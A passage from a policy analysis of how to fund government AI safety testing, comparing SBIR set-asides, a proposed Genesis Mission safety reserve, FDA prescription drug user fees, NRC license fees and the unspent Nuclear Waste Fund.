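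The universities have lost most of these fights. SBIR and its sister program have paid more than $81 billion to over 34,000 small businesses since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Some of these companies depend on repeat awards, and critics call them "SBIR mills". Small businesses also have their own committees in Congress, which can raise the percentage without having to cut any grants themselves. The genome ethics program funds a few hundred academics, who have no such committee. Its legal minimum is still 5 percent, as it was in 1993, while the SBIR share has grown sixteenfold. The comparison is imperfect because the ethics program began at a much higher percentage, but it fits Pierson's argument about programs with organized recipients.

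Even so, the small business programs stopped when their authority expired on September 30, 2025. Unlike the genome ethics rule, they need Congress to renew them every few years, and lawmakers were still arguing over reforms. Agencies stopped inviting proposals, and billions of dollars were frozen.

The lapse lasted six months. The Senate passed a compromise by voice vote on March 3, 2026, and the House followed two weeks later by 345 to 41, according to the International Economic Development Council's *Congress Reauthorizes the Small Business Innovation Research* (2026). President Trump signed it on April 13. It extends the programs until September 30, 2031, keeps the same percentages, and tightens checks on foreign ties. From fiscal 2027, agencies must also limit how many proposals one company can submit, which Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026)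 describes as an attempt to deal with the mills.

An expiry date can therefore bring back much of the risk that a set-aside otherwise avoids. An AI safety office that paid salaries from a reserved share would have a much harder time surviving a six-month funding gap than a company with other customers.

### From a share of AI research to fixed sums

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and ethical use (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023). They published the proposal in *Science* in 2024.

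A third of US federal AI research funding outside defense would be about $1.1 billion, based on the roughly $3.3 billion total for fiscal 2025 in CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. If the total stayed the same, much of that would have to come from other AI research, such as work on new methods or medical applications.

The amount of money an AI safety set-aside would redirect depends on what counts as safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined the National Science Foundation's AI grants and found that about 6 percent of the money went to robustness (making systems work reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), about 2 percent each to interpretability and fairness, and, more recently, about 5 percent to privacy. An agency that counted all of this could meet a 5 percent safety requirement several times over without awarding a new grant.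 The genome ethics program had less of this problem because almost nobody was doing the work before it started. An AI set-aside would need a narrow definition of safety, or a rule that counted only spending above the current level.

More recent American proposals mostly name sums or programs instead of a percentage:

- The New Lines Institute (2026) asked for $1.5 billion over five years for safety-critical research on systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. That is $300 million a year, or about 9 percent of the 2025 total.
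- The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million to set it up.
- Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act in December 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee.

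Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which appeared after the OpenAI incident of July 2026, supports Hassan's bill and calls on Congress to appropriate money for research on making AI reliable. It cites the Human Genome Project as an example of what federal investment can do but doesn't propose copying the project's ethics share.

Asking for a sum has a political advantage over asking for a percentage of an existing budget, because supporters don't have to say who would pay. With a percentage, every other recipient can see how much they would lose. But the sum has to get through the appropriations process, where CAISI has done badly.

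The idea of a fixed share has lasted longer in proposals about companies' own computing power. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares for safety research and for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. In its model, if taking it from customers would leave them with less than 63.5 percent of the total, they lose less service when it comes from capability research instead. The threshold depends on the paper's assumptions, and no public money is involved.

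### Three to five percent of the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a US program that uses AI to speed up scientific research, is the largest obvious candidate for a public set-aside. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. On July 22, 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities, and the projects range from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components.

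Reserving 3 to 5 percent of $5 billion would provide $150 million to $250 million, or 15 to 25 times CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million. But the $5 billion covers more than one year. If agencies spent it evenly over three years, the reserve would provide $50 million to $83 million a year. The top of that range would nearly cover the $84 million version of CAISI that the Institute for Progress recommends, but only for three years.

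The administration also hasn't secured all of the $5 billion. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, reports these pieces:

| Agency | Commitment | 3 to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, research awards | Over $250 million | $7.5 million to $12.5 million |
| Department of Defense, fiscal 2026 | Over $200 million | $6 million to $10 million |
| Department of Defense, fiscal 2027 | Over $1,300 million | $39 million to $65 million |
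| NASA, over several years | Over $100 million | $3 million to $5 million |

These add up to about $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the total. Most of that $1.85 billion is the Defense Department's fiscal 2027 money, and by early December Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget. The Defense Department would therefore contribute the largest identifiable part of a safety reserve, and it would probably want the research to serve its own systems. Companies and other partners have promised at least $800 million more, some of it in computing credits, but a rule about federal money wouldn't apply to their contributions.

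Most of the Genesis money comes from other research. Kovac reports that Kratsios told the House science committee it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. The Energy Department funded most of the early awards from its regular appropriations, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, although a 2025 law supplied $265 million for AI work there. The administration asked for another $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but the House signaled that it would not provide the money. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, believes that the Energy Department took $293 million from its program offices' research budgets, relabeled it, and made the same offices compete to win it back.

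A safety set-aside would thus take a share of money that other scientists had already lost. The next applicants for Genesis grants would lose first. The first round funded 278 projects involving 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so the loss would fall on institutions with political allies in nearly every state. If agencies then added money to the program to protect its AI projects, the loss would pass to the fields that had originally paid for Genesis, such as physics and materials science.

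The Human Genome Project's ethics program studied the effects of the project that paid for it. This precedent suggests that a Genesis reserve would be easiest to justify if it paid for research on the risks of Genesis's own tools, such as biology models that might help someone design a pathogen, or automated laboratories that run experiments without a person present. It would be harder to justify making cancer researchers pay for tests of commercial chatbots, which Genesis doesn't build. But those tests are CAISI's main job, so the reserve that is easiest to justify would do little for CAISI's budget.

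Whoever wrote the rule would also have to decide who awards the money. If Genesis managers did, they could favor research that raised no awkward questions about Genesis, as Andrews believed had happened at NIH. Congress could have the agencies transfer the reserve to NIST, but NIST is a partner in the program, and CAISI's director resigned in July after three months. The reserve would also be five times CAISI's own budget, and CAISI would struggle at first to award that much money well.

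Resistance to a reserve would depend partly on its timing. Watson promised the ethics share before most genome scientists had received any project money, so hardly anyone had to give up a grant. Genesis has already chosen its first projects, and an Energy Department official said in July that more awards would follow in the fall. A reserve that applied only to new awards would spare existing grants, but each round awarded before it began would reduce the money it could draw on.

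## Drug company fees at the FDA

An earmarked levy raises money from an industry instead of taking it from other researchers, as a set-aside does. Drug companies have paid part of the cost of reviewing their own products since fiscal 1993, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States, collected $1.458 billion in these fees in fiscal 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress has renewed the fees six times, and the current law expires in September 2027.

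### Why companies agreed to pay

In the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for approval to sell a new drug. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports an average wait of 33 months in 1991. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports more than 29 months for 1992 and says that 70 percent of new medicines won approval in another country first. The delay kept treatments from patients and cost companies sales while their patents were running out.

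Companies had opposed earlier fee plans because they expected Congress to use the money to replace tax funding, which would have left reviews as slow as before. The 1992 act answered that objection by limiting the fees to drug reviews and requiring that the money be "in addition to" what the FDA already spent on that work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. In exchange for the fees, the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions.

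The fee is low compared with what a company stands to gain. In fiscal 2027, an application that needs clinical data costs $4.6 million. A drug with $500 million in annual sales brings in that much in about three days, so a company would gladly pay the fee to get an answer one month sooner.

### How the fee works

Companies pay one fee when they submit an application and another every year for each approved product. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* sets the annual fee, called a program fee, at $416,857 for fiscal 2027. Small companies can ask the FDA to waive the fee on their first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee.

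By law, annual program fees supply 80 percent of the fee revenue, so most of the money comes from drugs already on sale. In fiscal 2025, companies paid program fees on about 2,780 products but application fees on the equivalent of 68 full applications. The FDA pools the money, and no company's fee pays for its own review. Program fees also keep the income steady. In fiscal 2024, application fees came in 25 percent below forecast, but higher program fees brought the total to within 0.2 percent of its target.

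Congress authorizes the fees for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a commitment letter that lists what the agency will do in return, mainly how fast it will decide on drug applications. The 1997 renewal shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments. The FDA aims to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of applications. No law requires it to, but it has to reach a new agreement with the same companies every five years.

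The promise that fees would add to public money remains in law as a set of conditions, called triggers, that the FDA must meet every year.

| Condition for collecting and spending fees | Required in fiscal 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Congress keeps the FDA's tax-funded budget for salaries and expenses at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation | $1,594 million | $3,522 million |
| The FDA keeps tax-funded spending on drug reviews at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation | $288 million | $399 million |
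| Congress specifies the amount of fees in an appropriations law | A figure in the law | $1,422 million |

If Congress cuts the agency's budget below the floor for salaries and expenses, the FDA has to refund the fees. The FDA can also spend fees only up to the amount Congress specifies in an appropriations law. In seven of the years between 1998 and 2009, companies paid more than that amount, and the FDA still can't spend the extra $79 million.

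### Whether the fees replaced tax money

The figures through 2001 come from *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The later figures come from the FDA.

| Fiscal year | Drug reviews paid for by fees ($ million) | Drug reviews paid for by taxes ($ million) | Fee share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0 | 120 | 0% |
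| 1993 | 9 | 127 | 7% |
| 1997 | 84 | 148 | 36% |
| 2001 | 161 | 163 | 50% |
| 2021 | 1,109 | 390 | 74% |
| 2025 | 1,360 | 399 | 77% |

After the fees began, tax funding for drug reviews grew slightly faster than inflation through 2001, and by 2025 it was 39 percent above its 1997 level in real terms. This counts against the prediction that lawmakers offset a levy after a few years. The triggers probably helped, because their floors are dollar amounts that anyone can check and the penalty for missing them is heavy. School districts that receive the federal grants Gordon studied are also barred from replacing their own money with that aid, but the rule is hard to enforce.

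The floors have weakened, though, because they rise only with inflation while the agency has grown. In 2025 Congress could have cut the FDA's tax-funded salaries and expenses by more than half before the agency had to refund any fees. The FDA could also have cut tax money for drug reviews by 28 percent.

Congress extended FDA user fees beyond prescription drugs to medical devices in 2002 and generic drugs in 2012. Industry fees made up over 46 percent of the agency's budget in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The prescription drug fee alone supplies roughly a fifth of the budget.

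### What the guarantee cost the rest of the agency

The FDA's other work lost staff and budget share while drug reviews were protected. GAO found that between fiscal 1992 and 2000, the number of staff reviewing drugs rose from 1,277 to 2,346, while staff for everything else, including food safety and medical devices, fell 15 percent, from 7,736 to 6,571. Spending on this other work rose 29 percent, only about 5 percent more than inflation, and its share of the budget fell from 83 to 71 percent.

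FDA officials gave the auditors two explanations. Between 1994 and 2001, Congress required pay raises for federal employees but gave the FDA no money to cover them, which cost the agency about $250 million. Congress increased the FDA's budget in those years but reserved almost all the increases for particular programs, such as food safety and tobacco.

The officials also blamed the rule that the FDA spend a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews. The agency couldn't tell exactly how much it had spent until it closed its books for the year. If it fell short, it would lose the fees and have to lay off reviewers, so it spent more than the minimum every year. The excess was 3 to 10 percent in most years, but 23 percent in 1996 and 18 percent in 1997, when the agency was also trying hard to meet its deadlines.

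Over nine years, the FDA spent about $107 million more than the floor required, money it could have used for other work. The 1997 renewal made that year's spending the new floor, so the FDA could no longer reverse its 18 percent overshoot. In 2002, Congress let the agency fall up to 5 percent short of the floor, but a shortfall of more than 3 percent would reduce later fees.

The officials had an interest in blaming Congress, and the pay raises cost more than twice as much as the excess spending. But even if the FDA had hit the floor exactly each year, other programs would have lost money, because a guarantee for one activity leaves less for the others when an agency's total barely grows. The fees added to the money for drug reviews, but the condition attached to them moved some tax money away from food and device safety.

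### How much faster reviews became

The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to GAO. For priority drugs it fell from 21 months to 6. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. But approval times for biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms, ranged from 12 to 32 months with no clear trend.

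The deadlines also changed how the FDA worked. The agency meets a deadline by finishing its review and answering the company, even if the answer is a list of problems to fix. The company then responds and waits through another round. The FDA approved 54 percent of standard applications in the first round in 1998, but only 37 percent in 2001.

Drug reviews were already getting faster before the fees began in 1992, so comparing review times before and after that year could give the fees too much credit. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Ernst Berndt and colleagues, 2005) adjusted for the earlier trend and still found that review times fell substantially further after the fees began.

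The money and the deadlines arrived together, so it is harder to say which produced the gain. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that reviews sped up as the FDA hired more staff, whether fees or taxes paid the salaries. That finding is narrower than a trade news site's headline about the study, *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2003). An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, however, finds little evidence that the FDA's budget affected review speed before the fees, and reports that other experts credit the new incentives and political pressure that came with the fees.

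If Carpenter and colleagues are right, Congress could have sped up drug reviews just as much with tax money. It had not done so, and drug companies were willing to pay.

### Deadlines and drug safety

Critics feared that faster reviews would lead the FDA to approve dangerous drugs. GAO tested this by counting drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Companies withdrew 6 of the 193 new drugs approved from 1985 through 1992 (3.1 percent) and 9 of the 259 approved from 1993 through 2000 (3.5 percent). At the earlier rate, they would have withdrawn about 8 of the 259, one fewer than they did.

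Comparing shorter periods gives a more alarming result. The withdrawal rate was 1.6 percent for drugs approved from 1993 through 1996 and 5.3 percent for those approved from 1997 through 2000. But it had been 4.4 percent for 1985 through 1988, before any company paid a fee. The FDA objected that nothing could be concluded from such small numbers. GAO agreed that they made the rates vary but stood by its analysis. The comparison is also biased in favor of the fees, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only a year or two when GAO counted, leaving less time for withdrawals.

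In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, Lurie (2002) took the audit as support for the consumer group Public Citizen's long-standing criticism of the act. He also cited the group's 1998 survey, in which FDA medical reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Their objections suggest that managers were overruling reviewers, but don't show that the drugs were unsafe.

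The best-known study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, looks at the deadlines. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used approval times for all drugs with a previously unapproved active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, and found that decisions had bunched up in the weeks just before a deadline.

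They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds that a drug later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

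FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal that July. Carpenter's team corrected some of its data but stood by its main finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that reviewers may approve the clear cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the last weeks. Those drugs would then have had more problems even without a deadline. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because the comparison group also included drugs that took longer than the deadline, and many of those were presumably doubtful too. The evidence is enough to raise concern about hurried decisions, but not to estimate how many patients they harmed.

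Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost, assuming that the fees caused all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the program and later withdrew. This leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the estimated benefit is large enough that the program probably did more good than harm.

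### The renewal due in 2027

The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and its replacement would run through fiscal 2032. The FDA opened the process in July 2025 with a public meeting, where Commissioner Martin Makary suggested lowering the fees, according to RAPS, an association of people who work on regulatory approvals. The agency and the industry finished their talks by May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on August 14 and took public comments until October 16 (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The health secretary has to send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027.

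The proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, which could ease some pressure in the last weeks of a review. It would also add meetings to settle factory problems that often delay approval. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first deal in thirty years to get shorter, cost less and include less hiring.

Even with a guaranteed income from fees, the FDA has had trouble spending what it already collects and hiring staff quickly. In 2025 its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million. By the end of that year, the main drug center had filled only one of the four reviewer jobs that a workload adjustment was meant to fund.

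The renewal still looks likely to pass. A senior FDA official said in November that the midterm elections probably wouldn't affect it, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The companies that pay the fee also want it renewed, and BIO, a biotechnology trade association, has called on Congress to act before the deadline. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers and applications would pile up.

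### The capture objection

Opponents of the 1992 act said it would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies for money. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The concern is that drug companies bargain over the FDA's goals, and that the FDA needs their agreement to keep three quarters of its drug-review budget.

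The terms of the agreements give this objection some support. The goals mostly concern speed and access to officials, such as how quickly the FDA must schedule a meeting. Until 2002, the FDA couldn't use the fees for broader monitoring of drugs after they went on sale, which catches rare side effects that trials miss. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted each agreement unchanged.

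Patient and consumer groups have less influence than the industry. In April 2026 the FDA gave consumer groups an overview of an agreement it had largely settled with the industry, according to FDA minutes (2026). After the talks closed, groups asked whether the agency would publish the changes it wanted made to the law, and the FDA agreed only to consider it.

Defenders answer that a fee doesn't buy approval. According to the opening statement at a 2002 House hearing, payment "in no way guarantees approval of a product" (U.S. Congress, 2002). A company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and since the FDA pools the money, no reviewer's salary depends on one company. The 2003 study by Carpenter and colleagues found no sign that the fees led the FDA to favor large companies.

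Congress has also expanded what the fees can fund. Starting in fiscal 2003, the FDA could spend them on monitoring newly approved drugs, and it planned to use about $71 million over five years to add 100 safety staff. The companies do not get everything they ask for. They questioned the FDA's spending during the latest talks, and the two sides had to work through disagreements.

These answers work better against the charge that fees bias the FDA's decisions than against the charge that they bias its agenda. Even if no company can buy an approval, companies can still influence what the FDA measures, and an agency that must report on its speed every year will assign staff to working faster. Congress could keep the fees but reduce this influence by including patients' groups in the negotiations, or by requiring goals for safety monitoring as demanding as those for approvals.

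### Whether AI testing has what made the fee possible

Drug companies accepted a fee because they needed something only the FDA could give them. AI developers who submit models to CAISI or the British institute don't depend on those institutes in the same way.

| What made the drug fee possible | Drug reviews | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| A legal barrier to the market | Companies can't sell a drug without approval | Developers can release a model without a government test |
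| A delay worth paying to shorten | More than two years in the early 1990s | No waiting time, unless the developer chooses a test |
| Public spending to build on | $120 million in 1992 | $10 million a year for CAISI |
| Many payers | About 2,780 products in 2025 | A few large developers |
| A promise that payers can check | A decision by a set date | Possible, such as a report within a set number of days |

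The legal barrier to selling a drug before approval matters most, because it makes a faster decision valuable. With voluntary testing of AI models, a developer that refuses to pay loses no sales, and rivals that pay get only the test. A faster test would still be worth something to a developer that had already decided to wait for the results, but that developer could also skip the test and release the model.

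Developers get some benefit from government testing. If testers find a flaw before criminals do, fixing it can save a company a great deal. The testers may also know about weapons or foreign hackers from classified sources that a company can't see. A good result from an independent body could reassure customers.

Developers now get most of these benefits in exchange for only staff time and early access to their models. Private testing firms can supply some of the benefits, and companies that never paid would share the others, such as greater public trust in AI. Voluntary fees might therefore raise modest sums from the most careful developers and nothing from the careless ones, whose models the government would most want to test.

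A government could give AI developers a reason to pay for testing in several ways. It could require a test before release, which would put developers in the same position as drug companies. It could buy AI services only from companies whose models had been tested, which would matter to those that want federal contracts. It could also give tested models some protection from lawsuits or from overlapping state rules. Any of these would also give companies a stronger reason to want an easy test.

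Deadlines would be harder to manage in AI than in medicine. A model could be replaced before a ten-month review ended, so companies would press for an answer within weeks. If the bunching that Carpenter's team found leads to worse decisions, rushed AI tests could have the same problem. A fee agreement could reduce the risk by promising prompt reports while letting testers extend a deadline when they find something serious, as the FDA's proposed letter would allow.

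Lawmakers could copy the funding floor, but it would protect very little at CAISI's present size. Suppose fees supplied $74 million a year on top of the existing $10 million. A $10 million floor would guarantee only 12 percent of the budget. By comparison, taxes paid for 93 percent of drug reviews in the first year of the FDA's fees. Congress would do better to raise the appropriation first and set the floor at the higher level.

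It would also need to protect the rest of NIST. If a floor applied only to CAISI while the House cut NIST's research account by 20 percent, the other laboratories would have to absorb the whole cut, much as the FDA's food and device programs did in the 1990s.

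## Nuclear safety fees and the unspent Nuclear Waste Fund

Industry fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget and about 84 percent of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and other users of radioactive material. From 1983 to 2014, power companies also paid a federal levy for burying their used fuel. The NRC has used its fees every year for decades, but about two thirds of the waste levy has never been spent on anything to do with waste, mainly because the federal budget counts the two kinds of receipts differently.

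### How the NRC gets its fees

Congress decides what share of the NRC's budget the fees must cover. A 1985 budget law required 33 percent, starting in fiscal 1987, and a 1987 law raised the share to at least 45 percent. A 1990 law raised it to about 100 percent, apart from some excluded costs. Congress used all three laws to reduce the deficit, so the fees replaced tax money instead of enlarging the NRC. Starting in 2001, Congress lowered the share by 2 percentage points a year, to 90 percent in 2005. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, passed in 2018, returned the share to about 100 percent, again with exclusions.

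The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the latest calculation:

1. In January 2026, Congress appropriated $971.5 million for the NRC.
2. The NRC subtracted $152.6 million of excluded costs, such as homeland security work and the fees it waives for nonprofit universities. That left about $818.8 million to collect.
3. It expected $188.2 million from service fees, which it charges at $337 an hour for work such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant.
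4. It divided the other $630.6 million among license holders as annual fees. Power reactors owed $527.6 million of this, or $5.554 million for each of the 95 reactors.

The fee laws require the NRC to collect this money but don't authorize it to spend any. Congress still has to appropriate the full budget each year, and the fees depend on the amount it chooses. In *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, testimony from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Cawley (2015) explains that the appropriation in effect triggers the fees. Budget officials therefore treat the fees as discretionary and subtract them from the appropriation. Only the remainder counts against the spending limit of the bill that funds the NRC.

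For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $892 million for the NRC and expected $756 million in fees, leaving $136 million to count against the limit. The House Appropriations Committee accepted the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

Cutting an agency funded by fees gives appropriators little extra money for other programs. The 2027 request is $79 million lower than the 2026 budget, but the fees would fall by about $63 million, so the cut would free only about $16 million.

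The fees haven't protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from staff losses or the effects of a government shutdown, though. Its fiscal 2026 budget paid for about 121 fewer full-time positions in direct regulatory work, mainly because of the administration's resignation program and other voluntary departures, and a shutdown reduced the work it could bill for. Even with the fees, the agency's budget rose by only 3 percent between fiscal 2017 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, while its staff fell by 18 percent, according to NRC budget figures.

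### Fewer reactors and new designs

Reactors split their total fee equally, so each closure raises the fee for the others. The United States had 104 operating power reactors in 2012 and 94 in 2025. If 104 reactors had shared the 2026 total, each would have owed about $5.07 million, or $480,000 less than the actual fee.

The 2018 law limits this effect by capping a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, at the fiscal 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million. The 2026 fee is 15 percent below that cap. If the total to collect stayed the same, the fee would reach the cap when the number of reactors fell to 80, and the NRC would then need either more tax money or a smaller budget. For now the number of reactors is rising. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status in 2025, and two other closed plants may restart.

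The NRC has to write rules and train staff for new reactor designs before any developer has a license. If annual fees covered this work, existing plants would pay for something that mostly helps their future competitors. The 2018 law excluded the work from the fees, and taxpayers paid $19.2 million for it in 2026.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further and cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors to the cost of the reviewers' pay and benefits, without the agency's overhead. These developers now pay $154 an hour instead of $337. The NRC set aside another $19.4 million of its 2026 appropriation to cover the difference. Both laws therefore moved part of the cost back under the spending limit, where it competes with other programs.

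The license holders complain mainly about the size of a budget they pay for but don't control. In comments on the 2026 fees, several asked the NRC to reduce their bills with money left over from earlier years. The NRC answered that this would lower the fees only if Congress directed it and cut the year's appropriation to match. One commenter asked why the agency's support services cost nearly as much as before when the agency had fewer staff. That cost fell by 0.5 percent, while the number of direct staff fell by 7 percent. The NRC replied that costs such as rent and computer systems don't shrink in proportion to staff.

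These answers are reasonable, but they won't satisfy a company that sees little benefit from the spending. A drug company gains sales if the FDA hires more reviewers. The owner of a licensed nuclear plant gains much less from more research or rulemaking, so it has a reason to want a smaller regulator. Companies that already sell an AI model might take the same view of a testing body that charged them every year.

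Under a May 2025 executive order, the NRC has also begun to cap what it charges for a review. Since October 2026, only an applicant's own failures can raise the cap, and neither applicants nor license holders pay any cost above it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, agreed with the goal of faster reviews but asked the NRC to drop the caps. Other commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap. The NRC expects the caps to make reviewers identify important safety problems earlier, but it is too soon to tell who is right.

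### A tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the government promised to start taking used fuel from power plants by January 1998 and to bury it permanently. In return, power companies would pay the full cost. From 1983 they paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, which came to about $750 million a year in later years. If a company passed on the whole fee, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year paid $10.

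The receipts went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which supporters of the bill expected to protect the program from annual budget fights. The bill's Senate manager called it "an assured source of funds". An early Senate bill would have let the government spend a similar fund without annual appropriations. The final act required an appropriation but called for budgets every three years instead of every year. In 1981, an analyst from Congress's technology office warned that lawmakers might put off the spending when budgets were tight (Hezir 2011, *Budget and Financial Management Improvements to the Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF)*).

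Most of the money then went unspent for reasons that built on one another:

1. The 1982 act set the fee in permanent law, so companies owed it whatever Congress appropriated. Budget officials therefore counted the receipts as a reduction in mandatory spending, which lowered the deficit in the year the money arrived.
2. Spending from the fund needed an appropriation, so it counted as discretionary. A 1987 law put it under the same cap as other domestic programs. The White House budget office also stopped giving the waste program its own planning target, and it had to compete with the rest of the Department of Energy.
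3. The receipts gave appropriators no extra room. To spend $750 million on waste, they had to take $750 million from other programs under the cap. If they spent nothing, the fee still reduced the deficit by $750 million.
4. The money could not make room in later years either. The budget counts cash when it arrives, and Bearden (2015), in *Nuclear Waste Fund*, explains that using old receipts to offset new spending would count them twice. The fund's interest doesn't help, because one part of the government pays it to another.

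By the end of fiscal 2015, companies had paid $21.6 billion in fees, and the government had spent $7.6 billion from the fund. The other $14 billion had reduced federal deficits, according to Cawley, and so had in effect helped pay for the rest of the government.

The Nuclear Waste Fund held $51.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. It earned about $1.9 billion in interest that year, while the program spent $11.7 million from it. The balance is almost entirely Treasury securities, which are debt the government owes itself. To spend it, Congress would have to raise taxes, borrow more or cut something else, just as if the fund were empty.

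The choice of burial site was also an obstacle. In 1987 Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration moved to abandon that site in 2010, and Congress provided no new money to build it. Hezir, a former White House budget official, attributes the program's failure largely to changes in the budget process. Without an agreed site, the program couldn't have spent most of the money. But the budget rules made it easy for appropriators to accept delay, since they could use the room under the cap for other programs.

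Power companies had contracts with the government and sued when it missed the 1998 deadline. By the end of fiscal 2015 they had received $5.3 billion in damages. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* reports a later estimate of what the government still owes. The damages come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for legal claims against the government. Taxpayers pay them, but they don't reduce any subcommittee's spending limit, so the lawmakers who could fund a solution don't have to find the money.

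Another lawsuit, brought by the nuclear industry and state utility regulators, ended the fee. In November 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Energy couldn't justify the fee without a plan for the waste, and ordered the department to reduce it to zero. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014. It could bring the fee back if it had a legally sound plan.

### Why nobody fixed the accounting

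Hezir lists eleven proposals between 1984 and 2005 for changing the fund's finances. Some would have allowed spending without an appropriation, and others would have subtracted the fee from the appropriation, as the NRC does. In 1997 the House and the Senate each passed a version, but neither became law.

If the fee no longer counted as a reduction in mandatory spending, official estimates of that spending would have risen by about $750 million a year, and lawmakers would have needed an offset. Even after companies stopped paying, CBO's projections included half of the fee, $385 million a year, in case the department brought it back. According to CBO, H.R. 3053, a House bill that would have credited future fees against the cost of building a repository, faced the same classification problem.

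Budget officials have sometimes reclassified fees without a new law. They did so in the fiscal 1996 budget for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, and its fees now cover nearly all of its appropriation. Hezir argues they could have done the same for the waste fee. White House budget staff thought reclassifying it required legislation, partly because the rate was set in law, and expected Congress's scorekeepers to reject the change. It is much easier to choose the right classification when writing a levy than to change it after the government has come to rely on the receipts.

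### When an earmark binds later politicians

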